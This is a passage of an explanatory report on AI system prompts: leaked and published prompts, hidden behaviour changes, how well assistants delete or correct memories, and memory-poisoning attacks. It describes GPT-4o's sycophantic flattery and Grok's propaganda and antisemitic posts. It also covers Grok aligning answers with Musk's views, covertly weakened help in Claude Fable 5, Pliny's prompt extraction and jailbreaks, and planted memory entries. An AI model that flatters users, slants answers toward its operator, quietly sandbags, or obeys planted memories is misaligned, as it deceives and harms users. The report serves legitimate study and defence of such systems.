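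GPT-4o's ratings are a better measure because they are based on whether each memory follows from the conversation. It rated 77 percent of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as reasonable inferences, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. The last two groups total about 185 entries, or nearly three for each person with memories. Some of these entries may have been correct but drawn from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to.

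The mistakes in the published examples are small. One person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. Another asked for cheap meals that would give them more energy, and ChatGPT recorded that the user wants to improve their energy levels through diet. The same kind of inference could do more harm with a medical question. If Dana had asked about blood pressure tablets for her mother and ChatGPT had recorded that Dana takes them, the error could affect later advice.

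Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory also tended to turn a passing mention of symptoms into a lasting description of the person's condition. They used a language model to assess the entries, so this finding also depends on the model's accuracy. Symptoms usually go away, so a stored diagnosis can outlast them unless something removes it. Neither their study nor the ratings by GPT-4o tested whether entries that were accurate when saved were still true months later.

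Dash and colleagues also built Attribution Shield, a tool that predicts what ChatGPT might store from a message and suggests a more general wording before anything is stored. For example, it would change "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to a question about strategies for quitting. The researchers tested it on about 36 messages and judged that nearly all the rewrites revealed less about the user, and that 87 to 91 percent still got an equally useful answer. Dana could ask whether ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril without mentioning that she takes it. But she would have to do this every time, and the assistant could never use her prescription to warn her about a risk she hadn't thought to ask about.

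## What prompt leaks and hidden changes have shown

Outsiders can often recover a prompt that a company meant to keep hidden, sometimes within hours of a product's release. Some recovered prompts contained instructions that users had good reason to object to. Other well-known incidents were caused by the model's training or the company's software, and reading the prompt would have revealed little about the cause.

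### Bing Chat, and Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump

On 9 February 2023, within days of Bing Chat's first users getting access, Kevin Liu got Microsoft's chatbot to reveal its rules. Willison (2023) quoted them the same day. The rules required the chatbot to call itself Bing Search, conceal its internal codename, Sydney, and write no jokes or poems for influential politicians. It also had to decline requests for the rules because they were "confidential and permanent". Microsoft confirmed that the rules were real but, according to BGR, described them as "part of an evolving list of controls", which meant they could change. The quoted rules did users no obvious harm.

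The first Grok case was more serious. In February 2025, about a week after xAI released Grok 3, VentureBeat reported that an X user known as Wyatt Walls had posted screenshots of an instruction in its prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI hadn't yet begun publishing its prompts, but it didn't try to stop Grok from repeating them.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction. He said that an employee had added it without asking anyone and that Musk wasn't involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed it once people pointed it out. "If you ask me, the system is working as it should," Babuschkin wrote. Readable prompts did help here, since outsiders caught a change that xAI's own review had missed. But one employee had still been able to change what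 Grok read before answering the public.

Removing the line didn't bring back the old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspects further training or some other control, which is plausible, but a routine update to the model could have had the same effect. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be more open about such controls.

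The Future of Life Institute dates this incident to February 2024, but the Fortune article it cites, by Nolan, is from 24 February 2025, and Grok 3 didn't exist a year earlier.

### GPT-4o's flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and it became sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model was slightly off. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it.

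OpenAI responded first by changing the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, then began restoring the earlier model on Monday. Willison (2025) describes the prompt change as a temporary fix while OpenAI completed the rollback.

A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted the prompt from the flattering version and compared it with the prompt in use after the rollback. Fortune (2025) reported that he had found changes that could have caused the flattery. OpenAI's timeline suggests that at least some of the differences were instead made to fix it. The earlier wording may have contributed, but a new instruction can reduce a behaviour that the old instruction didn't cause. Someone who read only the two prompts could easily have misidentified the cause.

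OpenAI's *Model Spec*, another public document, was more useful. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that it has a section against sycophancy. He could therefore show, without knowing anything about the prompt, that OpenAI had released a model that broke the company's own policy.

### Grok and South Africa

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers people on X. Users noticed the same day, because replies to unrelated questions contained long passages about "white genocide" in South Africa. One person had asked about a picture of a dog, and another about a baseball player's performance. New York Times reporter Aric Toler documented the pattern. Some replies included the claim that Grok had been instructed to treat the genocide as real.

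xAI gave its explanation less than two days after the change. Its statement, quoted by IT-Online, said that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated company policy. Whoever made it had got around the review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. xAI didn't name the person, Neowin (2025) noted. It restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

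On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested this may have been a side effect of the altered prompt, which reportedly included an instruction to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives". That wording comes from Grok's own account of its prompt, and xAI hadn't confirmed a connection. By 21 May Grok was answering questions on both subjects from mainstream academic sources.

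### Grok's antisemitic posts

Less than two months later, xAI's published prompts led people to the wrong explanation for Grok's behavior. PolitiFact reported that xAI had added public instructions over the 4 July weekend telling Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison guessed that the new public instructions were responsible. xAI deleted the instruction about politically incorrect claims on 9 July, which would have made his guess look right.

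xAI's own account, published late on 11 July, was different. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, a software update had brought old, discarded instructions back into Grok's context, where they stayed for 16 hours. xAI's engineers ran experiments, including some in which they removed parts of the instructions, to find which lines did the damage.

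xAI blamed three passages in the prompt. One was the line about offending "people who are politically correct", which xAI had never included in its published prompts. The other two were instructions to match the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. xAI said the three passages made Grok put engagement ahead of its values and repeat the hatred already in a thread.

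xAI's own statement blamed the July posts on a faulty update. Neumann and colleagues write that the company attributed them to "unauthorized changes", but that was its explanation in May, and it had blamed an unapproved change in February too. Nobody outside xAI has confirmed the cause of the July posts, though one later edit fits the company's account. On 12 July xAI added a line to the public prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers if they were well substantiated. It probably wouldn't have done that if it thought the earlier version had caused the posts.

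The programmer Ian Bicking doubted that a prompt alone could explain the posts, because a small change of wording doesn't make other companies' models racist. This objection also applies to the prompt lines xAI blamed, none of which mentions Jews or Hitler. Those lines may well have triggered the posts, but they probably wouldn't have had that effect on a better-trained model.

Grok had another fault that month that its prompt would not have explained. When users asked Grok 4 about controversial subjects such as Israel and Gaza, it sometimes searched X for Musk's opinion before answering. xAI said the model had inferred that it should align with the company. Willison could quote the search query, which revealed more than any instruction did. xAI then added an instruction to base answers on "independent analysis".

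### Grok's personas and the Shanghai convictions

The prompts for some of Grok's optional characters became public in August 2025. In *AISPA*, the audit of 88 products, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite one in which xAI asked the model to play a "crazy conspiracist" who believes that "a secret global cabal controls the world". They believe the personas were deliberately designed to push conspiratorial thinking.

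Someone who knowingly picks such a character for fun is not deceived in the same way as someone who asks about a dog and gets propaganda. The harm is greater if the user starts to take the character seriously. The text shows that xAI instructed the model to produce conspiracy theories, so the company was responsible for them and couldn't claim that the model had drifted into them.

Prompts can also be evidence of a crime. Lin and colleagues report that a Shanghai court sent two developers of an AI companion app to prison after finding that they had "written and modified system prompts to bypass the ethical constraints" so that the app would produce prohibited content for profit. Their account ends with the sentencing, so it is unclear whether the convictions are final.

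One criminal case in one country can't establish a rule as broad as the one Lin and colleagues draw from the ruling, that legal responsibility falls on whoever controls the system prompt. The developers in this case wrote the instructions and made money from the result. It would be much harder to assign blame for Grok's July posts, which xAI attributes to a software update that restored text the company had already discarded.

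### The creature ban in Codex

Codex's instructions banned mention of goblins and other creatures. The ban was public without a leak because OpenAI had posted the text itself, as Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* explained. Willison quoted the line in April 2026, and OpenAI published an explanation the next day.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to GPT-5.1. OpenAI offered a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT and rewarded the model in training for playful metaphors about mythical creatures. The metaphors continued after OpenAI retired the personality, according to 9to5Mac, and employees kept reporting them. OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause. According to Vaughan's *The Goblin Incident* (2026), this is why OpenAI put a ban in the prompt, where it appears twice.

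The ban was public, but readers couldn't have worked out from it that a discontinued personality setting had caused the problem. Publishing it seems to have led to nothing worse for OpenAI than a few days of jokes.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within about a day, Pliny posted what he described as its full 1,585-line system prompt, according to AlphaSignal's *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents* (2026). Much of it covered tools, files, search, memory and citations. AlphaSignal treated it mostly as a guide to getting good work out of the model, which does not harm Anthropic.

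The prompts for the next two versions also leaked, faster each time. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026), reported that Pliny had Fable 5.1's prompt within hours. It had about 275,000 characters, ten times the length of the prompt Anthropic published. 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026) reported that he needed little more than two hours to get Fable 5.2's prompt in November, and that it had 953,659 characters, compared with 31,881 in the official version.

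On those figures, Anthropic published about 3 percent of the Fable 5.2 text, but that percentage overstates how secretive it was about Claude's rules. Descriptions of 128 tools take up about 330,000 of the characters. Pliny also reportedly got the text from Claude Code, while Anthropic's archive covers the chat apps, so the two texts may belong to different products. Still, the part of the Fable 5.2 text on behaviour, memory and safety is about 196,000 characters, six times as long as everything Anthropic published.

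Anthropic itself disclosed a more important secret about Fable 5 in the model's 319-page system card, a document describing the model and its safety tests. Claude would give weaker help with requests aimed at developing advanced language models, to avoid speeding up AI development by others. These limits would "not be visible to the user", whereas users whose requests touched on cybersecurity or biology would see a notice that a less powerful model was answering. Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

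Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's list of three methods: modifying the prompt, which changes the context; steering vectors, which shift the model's internal calculations; and a small amount of extra training. A user who could read the entire context still could not have seen the steering vectors or the extra training.

AI researchers objected within hours of the release. A person could ask for help, get a deliberately poor answer and blame the model or themselves. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called the policy "secret sabotage". Within two days Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible. Flagged requests would go to an older model, Opus 4.8, with a notice each time, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal.

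Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the safeguards. In a statement that Willison reproduced, it said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time to build. An invisible one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms once the safeguards were visible. It kept the restriction but stopped hiding it, so people whose work it affects can at least go elsewhere.

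According to 凤凰网, a related passage in the Fable 5.2 text says that during training, Anthropic weakened the model's ability to optimise accelerator kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. It also tells Claude to distrust its own judgement on such tasks and consult outside documentation. 凤凰网 presents this as making Claude play dumb, but if the model really is weaker at this work, telling it to check its answers helps the user. A developer paying for help with such code would still want to know about the weakness beforehand.

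### Which faults a reader could have found

The incidents differ in how much a reader of the prompt could have learned.

| Incident | Where the fault lay | How outsiders noticed | What the prompt could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on Musk and Trump | An instruction | By reading the prompt | The cause |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Mainly an update to the model | From the answers | The temporary repair, and perhaps a contributing line |
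| Grok on South Africa | An instruction | From the answers | The cause, but only in the altered version |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Old instructions restored by a software update, and probably training | From the posts | A wrong suspect in the published version; the lines xAI blamed in the one in use |
| Grok's personas | Instructions | By reading the prompts | The cause |
| Creatures in Codex | Rewards in training | From the answers, then the prompt | The repair |
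| Fable 5's hidden limits | A company policy | By reading the system card | At most one of the three methods |

Grok's instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk and Trump spread misinformation is the best argument for readable prompts, because its effect was hard to notice. Someone who asked who spreads misinformation would have received a normal-looking answer with some sources missing. Grok's replies about South Africa were so bizarre that people would have complained whether or not xAI published its prompts, but publication would have helped them find the cause sooner and check xAI's explanation.

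For a few days in July, the published text was worse than no text, because it led people to a convincing but wrong explanation. This is an argument for publishing all the text in use, including any that old code can bring back. It also shows why journalists and regulators shouldn't treat a suspicious line as proof. xAI had to run experiments to identify the lines it blamed, and outsiders would have needed the text and access to the same model to run similar ones.

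Some faults occur because a company left an instruction out of the prompt. Lin and colleagues mention a customer service bot that invented a refund policy and a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a $76,000 vehicle for $1. Reading those prompts might have revealed a gap, but only to someone who knew which rule to look for.

Seeing the full context, including the prompt, would not have explained the flattery or the goblins. To understand faults like these, outsiders need to know when a company changes its model and what the change is meant to achieve. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI admitted that it had said too little in its release notes and promised to announce such updates in future.

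### Whether disclosure weakened safeguards

Anthropic has published Claude's chat prompts since August 2024, and OpenAI has kept Codex's prompt in open-source code since 2025. In their statements about the incidents above, no company attributed an attack to someone reading a published prompt. The worst harm, in July 2025, came from text that xAI hadn't published.

This is weak evidence that disclosure is safe, partly because companies choose what to publish. Anthropic's archive, for example, leaves out the wording of its safety reminders, so its long record is little guide to what would happen if attackers had that wording. Leaks have since exposed much more of Claude's context, but successful attackers rarely explain which document helped them.

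Fable 5 allows a rough comparison of jailbreaking before and after its prompt became public. Before the release, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. By 5 June, they had made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks, but no universal jailbreak, which would work on all kinds of request. Pliny posted the prompt soon after the release on 9 June. The next day, he posted screenshots that appeared to show Fable 5 complying with high-risk requests.

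The new jailbreaks came after the leak, but that doesn't show that the leak made them possible. People had found task-specific jailbreaks before the leak, and AlphaSignal describes the new ones as task-specific too. Pliny is also an unusually skilled attacker who might have succeeded without the prompt. Nobody knows how many attempts he made, so his success rate can't be compared with the bounty's.

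None of these incidents comes with a controlled measurement of how much protection secrecy gives, and Neumann and colleagues don't measure it either. To measure it properly, experimenters would give two groups of equally skilled attackers the same model, safeguards and number of attempts, but let only one group read the prompt. They would repeat this for different kinds of text, because a list of tools and an exception for clinicians don't carry the same risk.

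Without such numbers, developers have to rely on conflicting guidance. OWASP tells them to assume that people can discover hidden context. Neumann and colleagues cite Microsoft workshop material that recommends instructing a model to "respectfully decline" when asked for its prompt because it is "confidential and permanent". That wording comes from Bing Chat's rules, which became public within days.

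A developer can follow both pieces of advice by asking the model to keep its prompt private and building the product as though it won't. But the model's refusal to reveal the prompt will mostly deter casual users, who are the least likely to attack the system.

Anthropic's explanation of its hidden limits is a better argument for secrecy, although it supports hiding when a safeguard acts, not what the rules say. An attacker who sees a notice whenever a safeguard acts can change the request and try again, but one who only gets a poor answer can't tell whether to continue. Denying attackers that feedback matters more than hiding the wording of a rule that people can find by experiment.

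But Anthropic had already chosen visible safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, where a successful attack could do the most damage. It evidently thought that, given time, it could make them able to withstand probing. By Anthropic's own account, then, it didn't need invisible safeguards, but used them to release Fable 5 sooner and annoy fewer people.

### What case reports leave out

Four of these incidents involve Grok, but its problems are easier to detect, so the count doesn't show how much more likely xAI is than other companies to hide harmful instructions. Grok answers people in public on X, where thousands of users can compare its replies. Most people talk to ChatGPT and Claude in private, so a strange answer may never reach anyone who could recognise it as part of a pattern. xAI also made its prompts easier to read than most companies did, which gave outsiders a better chance of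 finding harmful instructions. Even public evidence can disappear, though. The Decoder reported that X seemed to have systematically deleted Grok's replies about South Africa.

Instructions that change answers only slightly are the most likely to escape notice. An instruction that made Dana's assistant mention one pharmacy's painkillers a little more often wouldn't produce absurd replies that a reporter could collect. Jiang and colleagues' experiment with hidden business goals shows that many models would follow such an instruction. Case reports can't show how many companies have written such instructions, and a year without a scandal isn't evidence that none have.

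Successful secrecy leaves even less evidence. If an attacker gives up because the wording of a rule is hidden, there is no incident to report, and the attacker has no reason to mention it. The cases could therefore understate the benefits of secrecy as well as its costs.

Companies are better placed to find out whether leaked prompts help attackers. Outsiders have extracted and posted the prompts of three successive Anthropic models, each on a known date, so Anthropic could compare how often attacks succeeded before and after each leak. The comparison would have to account for the unusual number of attackers in launch weeks, but it would still be much better evidence than screenshots.

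## Whether memory can be corrected and protected in tests

Deleting or correcting a memory only helps if the assistant then stops using the old information. In tests published in 2026, memory software usually failed when users asked for such changes in conversation. Planted entries also easily misled the software until researchers added a separate screening step.

### What the HEAMS tests measure

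*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) compares memory systems, the software that stores and retrieves an assistant's memories. It tests how well each system helps a model with its tasks, protects privacy, obeys the user and withstands attacks. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, did the work in collaboration with Mozilla, which funded it.

The researchers tested three published systems (Mem0, Letta and HippoRAG 2), their own prototype called MilaMem, and a simple baseline that pastes the recent history into the context. They did not test the memory in ChatGPT or Claude. They ran each system once, in one configuration and only in chat, through a common interface that leaves out some of the published systems' features. GPT-5.6 Luna answered all the questions.

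The transparency test checks whether a user can find out what is in memory by asking the model. The researchers load entries from a long conversation into memory and ask the model what it has stored on a topic. A second model then gives the reply full, half or no credit on each of several criteria, such as whether it is complete, cites the right sources, separates current from outdated entries and leaves out unrelated details.

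The deletion and editing test uses 100 scenarios from *MEME* (2026), a benchmark about linked facts. Over several conversations, the user tells the assistant about themselves, then changes one fact and asks it to forget another. In one example, a user mentions a pottery hobby and later asks the assistant to forget it. The assistant passes only if it could name the hobby before the request and doesn't reveal it afterwards. Without the first condition, a model with no memory would have passed 94 of the 100 deletion questions.

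For edits, the scored question is about a fact that should change as a result of the edit. For example, a user might say they will switch to a particular drug if they develop high blood pressure, and later report the diagnosis. If the assistant is then asked which drug the user takes, it should name the new one. The 100 scenarios contain 164 such questions, which Goel and colleagues count as edit requests.

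| System | Average score for accounts of memory | Accounts that met every criterion, of 320 | Deletions, of 100 | Edits, of 164 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent history in context | 84% | 187 | 0 | 1 |
| MilaMem | 83% | 165 | 47 | 5 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 82% | 174 | 0 | 6 |
| Mem0 | 81% | 157 | 0 | 4 |
| Letta | 66% | 111 | 19 | 6 |

HippoRAG 2 answered the most questions correctly in one test of recall from long conversations, but it carried out none of the deletions it was asked to make.

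### Asking the model compared with reading the entries

The average scores make the models' accounts look more reliable than they were. A control with no memory scored 35 percent, mostly for correctly reporting that nothing matched and for not mentioning unrelated details. When the user asked only for the stored information on a topic, the systems gave a complete answer in just 27 to 32 of 80 cases, and they fully separated current entries from outdated ones in 20 to 37 of 80.

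Goel and colleagues can't tell whether the missing information was lost in storage, retrieval or the reply. The baseline keeps entries word for word, and most scenarios involve no more than about a dozen short ones, so the model could probably read all of them. Yet it met every criterion in only 187 of 320 cases, so some of the loss probably happens when the model describes what it has read. The exact scores are uncertain because the researchers didn't check the scoring model's judgements against people's.

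Reading the entries directly avoids these steps. Suppose the assistant's memory about Dana contains both lisinopril and a tablet she stopped taking last year. If she asks the assistant about her medicines, it may mention only one. A list of the entries would show her both, and ideally the source of each. The models were especially bad at giving sources. Depending on the system, they attributed the stored facts fully and correctly in 1 to 38 of 67 cases.

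*FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial AI agents, found that the memory users could see contained on average 20 percent less information than the total stored. The wording of a question also affected what the agents disclosed, and adversarial questions could bring out health information that direct ones might miss. A user who asks directly and gets a harmless answer has therefore learned little about what else the agent has stored.

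### Why deletion requests fail

Most of the zeros in the table occurred because nothing connected the user's request to a working delete function. HippoRAG 2 can delete a passage only if it receives the exact text. Mem0 can delete a record by its ID, but the researchers' interface didn't expose that function. The baseline has no delete function. These results are poor evidence about what a delete button on a settings page would do, but they show that an assistant can accept "forget that" in conversation while its memory stays the same.

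Letta and MilaMem do act on such requests. Letta's agent can edit its main notes but can't delete archived passages or the conversation history. MilaMem searches for likely matches, has a model choose among them and hides up to five from future searches. It then reports which entries it hid but doesn't check whether the same fact appears elsewhere. The hidden text also stays in a raw log, so the 47 successes mean only that the assistant stopped revealing the fact, not that the system had erased it.

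Copies of a fact make it harder to delete. During this test, the systems also stored the questions and answers, so asking about a fact before deleting it could create another copy. If a product did the same, users could make a fact harder to delete by checking whether the product had stored it.

A more capable model can make deletion in conversation more reliable. In a smaller *MEME* experiment, a system that keeps its memory in a single text file carried out 4 of 20 deletions with a cheap model managing the file and 16 of 20 with Claude Opus 4.7. Opus was worse at recalling facts word for word and cost about 23 times as much to run, so a platform serving free users has a reason to choose the cheaper model.

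### Forgetting under closer questioning

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. Its benchmark, Bemula, contains 135 requests to forget, spread over 50 artificial conversation histories. Some requests concern a single fact, while others cover a category, a period of time or a conclusion the system could draw from other facts. A system passes if it knew the information before the request, stops revealing it afterwards even under questions designed to extract it, keeps the user's other memories and can still learn similar facts.

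The best combination of memory system and model passed 2 of the 135 requests, and most passed none. A single slip counts as a failure, so the assistants did not necessarily repeat the information openly in the other 133 cases. On direct questions alone, success ranged from 7 to 54 percent. These scores are somewhat better supported than those in HEAMS, because people checked 100 of the scoring model's decisions and agreed with 98.

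Xie and colleagues found that many requests never reached the stored memories. One system saved the request to forget as an ordinary message. Other systems removed too much, and one deleted a street address that nobody had asked it to delete. A model that had the whole history in its context often refused to discuss unrelated facts as well. Of its 81 failures to preserve other memories, 66 were blanket replies that it didn't have the information. A user who gets that reply could easily think the deletion had worked, when the model is only declining to answer.

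### Correcting a fact and everything that depends on it

The edit scores in HEAMS are so low partly because the test is hard. According to *MEME*, most systems stored both the rule linking two facts and the later change, but failed to retrieve or use the change. One system recorded the change in a daily log but kept answering from a topic page that still had the old value.

The scoring is also strict. An answer fails if it hedges, gives both values or describes the new one as a future plan. The safest reply about a prescription may be "you said you would switch, have you done so?", but it would count as a failure. The result of 6 out of 164 is good evidence that a correction in one place doesn't reliably spread to related facts, but it doesn't show that assistants ignore 96 percent of ordinary corrections.

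Bemula tests simple replacement more directly. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9 percent of the time. But the old value usually stayed in memory, and no system withheld it in more than 30.5 percent of attempts to extract it. If Dana told such an assistant about a new tablet, it would probably name the right one when she asked, but it could still mention the old one when answering a different question.

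These failures strengthen the case for direct controls. Goel and colleagues recommend interfaces where people can delete or correct individual memories, though they didn't test one. A button on an entry removes any doubt about which entry the user means. But it doesn't find other copies of the same fact, which is why deleting a fact from ChatGPT can take many separate steps.

### Screening out planted entries

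To test security, Goel and colleagues took 360 harmful entries from *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), 60 for each of six kinds of attack. The original benchmark also measures whether an attacker can get an agent to save an entry. HEAMS skips that step and submits the entries directly to memory, so it measures only what happens afterward. A system resists an attack if the model's answer doesn't follow the planted text.

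The researchers tested only MilaMem. Without screening, it resisted 144 of the 360 attempts, or 40 percent. They then had another model check entries for signs of an attack:

- Checking entries before storage raised the number resisted to 306.
- Checking them at recall, before the answering model could read them, raised it to 296.
- Doing both raised it to 319, or 88.6 percent, so 41 attempts still succeeded.

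The improvement is large, but the researchers wrote the screening rules using examples from the same benchmark, so the screen might do worse against unfamiliar attacks. The test also contained no harmless entries, so it can't show how many legitimate memories the screen would discard. In the kind of attack that succeeded most often against the full screen, the question itself repeated the harmful text, so some of those failures may have had nothing to do with memory.

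The rules also target specific harms, such as leaking passwords, sending data to outsiders or switching off safeguards. They exempt ordinary facts about the user and harmless preferences. A planted note that Dana tolerates only one brand of painkiller looks like an ordinary fact, so it would probably get through.

Attempts to poison the memory of deployed assistants look more like Dana's case than like the benchmark's attacks. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different texts meant to make assistants remember a company favourably, often as a trusted source. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses promoting themselves, not criminal hackers. Their success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Because Microsoft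 counted attempts, its figures don't show how many users' memories were changed.

### What screening rules cost

HEAMS measures the drawbacks of rules in two privacy tests. In the first, a user forbids MilaMem to keep one category of information, with an instruction such as "Do not retain the user's health information." The test applied each of 12 such rules to 96 short facts, for a total of 1,152 cases. Without enforcement, MilaMem kept everything. When a model enforced the rules, MilaMem kept the fact in at most 15 of the 96 cases where it should have dropped it, but lost the fact in 164 of the 1,056 cases where it was allowed to keep it.

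The losses were mainly facts that look sensitive. The enforcing model blocked health facts in 44 of the 88 cases where the user had forbidden something else, and government ID facts in 62 of 88. It blocked no permitted facts about pets, travel or work. If Dana told such a system not to store facts about her legal affairs, it might discard her prescription too, and she would find out only when the assistant failed to use it.

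The second test had the model write 729 emails and chat messages using stored information, some of which was inappropriate to share with the recipient. A rule that let the model recall sensitive memories only when the task clearly needed them reduced the number of messages with leaks from 420 to 232. Helpful messages fell from 546 to 511, but messages that were both helpful and free of leaks rose from 225 to 335. That looks like a good tradeoff for email, but if the rule withheld a memory about medication, the model could miss a drug interaction, which could matter more than many small leaks.

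Keeping information out of memory may still be more dependable than removing it later. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a tool that applies a user's standing rules before anything enters memory, but lets the assistant use the information in the current conversation. The 15 people who tried it described it as more usable and trustworthy than deleting entries afterwards. The sample is small, and the HEAMS results suggest that users would also need to see what the rules had blocked.

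### Whether users could find a planted entry

Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's memory and remove entries they don't remember creating. That is a poor test of whether an entry is genuine, because users seem to have asked for very few of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues studied. Following the advice could mean deleting nearly all of them.

Checking whether an entry is true works better for personal facts. Dana knows which painkillers she can take, so she could spot the false note at once, while a screening model has no way to verify it. She would have more trouble with an entry that lists a health website as reliable. The website's owner might have planted it, or the assistant might have inferred it from her questions. Showing the source and date beside each entry would help her tell which had happened.

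Inspection also helps only if the user looks at what is stored. Microsoft concedes that people may not realise anything is wrong and wouldn't know how to check. Xu and colleagues make a similar objection to controls that rely on users to discover what the system has stored. None of these studies gave people a memory list with planted entries and measured how many they found, so the benefit of inspection is plausible but unmeasured. Inspection is most valuable for catching the false facts and promotional notes that automatic screening is likely to miss.

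### Whether edit access helps attackers

The attempts Microsoft documented exploited the assistant's own ability to save memories, so they didn't need access to the user's memory settings. Removing the edit page would not stop such attempts, and it would deprive victims of the easiest way to repair the damage.

Editing by conversation is riskier. If an assistant follows every memory instruction in the text it reads, one planted in a web page could make it forget an allergy as easily as remember a brand. HEAMS doesn't test planted deletion requests. A platform could reduce the risk by asking the user to confirm important changes with a button that the model can't press. It would have to decide which changes are important, since people soon stop reading confirmations that appear all the time.

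Someone who gets into the account, such as a partner with the user's password, could use an edit page to add a false entry or delete a true one without leaving any trace in the conversation. A history of changes with an undo option would let the owner reverse the damage, but the platform would have to keep deleted information for a while, which conflicts with a user's wish to erase it. *MemSecBench* (2026) includes a test of whether a system can remove a poisoned memory without wiping everything, including the entries the user relies on.

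The screening rules in HEAMS would probably also let through the false pharmacist's entry, because it looks like an ordinary fact about the user. But the edit page lets him do little that he couldn't do with an ordinary message, and people who control the conversation history can go further by inserting statements the model never made.

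## What happens when users can edit the conversation

Someone who can edit the whole conversation history can change both their own messages and what the model appears to have said. Consumer apps mostly let people edit only their own messages. Developers can write both sides of the conversation, although Anthropic restricted this in several ways during 2026.

### Who can edit what

Consumer apps differ in which messages users can edit, according to *Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026). Gemini and Duck.ai let users edit only their latest message. ChatGPT and Claude let them edit any of their messages, which starts a new branch of the conversation and leaves the old one intact. In those two apps, a user whose assistant made a mistake ten messages ago can reword the message that led to it, but must then continue without the later exchanges. According to the paper, none of the four apps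 lets users remove one exchange from the middle and keep the rest.

Programs for running open models, including many role-play apps, often let people rewrite the model's replies too. A player might correct a character's name in a reply so that the model doesn't repeat the wrong one. Developers can do much the same with Claude through the API, which lets them supply replies that Claude never wrote. Anthropic's test page, the playground, supports every API setting, according to the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

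| Where | What a person can change | What happens to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Duck.ai | Their latest message | A new version takes its place |
| ChatGPT and Claude apps | Any of their own messages | It stays in the old branch |
| Many open-source and role-play programs | Any message, including the model's | Often lost, unless the program keeps versions |
| Claude's API | Everything the developer's software sends | It survives only if someone keeps a copy |

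### Why a model accepts an altered reply

A model's only record of its earlier replies is the text in the conversation labelled as its own. If someone changes that text but keeps the label, the model has no original to compare it with. At most, it can detect that the words are unlike what it would normally write.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced GPT-5.2's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. In one conversation, the model apologised for the text as if it had written it, saying that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

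A model also tends to build on its earlier replies, even when they are wrong. Suppose Dana says her knee hurts after running, and the model wrongly assumes she twisted it. She explains that the pain came on over several months. When she later asks for a training plan, the model may still plan around a sprain, because its mistaken reply is in the context alongside her correction. If she could delete that reply, the model would read only her description and would be more likely to plan for the right problem.

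In a real programming conversation described by Huang and colleagues, a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for drawing complex data as a map of points, and later asked to use another method, t-SNE, instead. The model carried over a setting from the UMAP code that was wrong in the new program. Without the earlier reply in its context, the model wrote correct code.

The researchers had another model examine 729 GPT-5.2 replies in 150 real conversations to estimate how common this is. It found errors or habits carried over from earlier replies in 14.3 percent of the replies and 39.3 percent of the conversations. These figures are approximate because the researchers checked only some of the cases by hand. The most common problem was that GPT-5.2 kept following an earlier reply after the user had asked for something else.

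*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses the problem as an inequality for tasks that a user explains bit by bit:

P(correct | user's messages and model's replies) < P(correct | user's messages alone)

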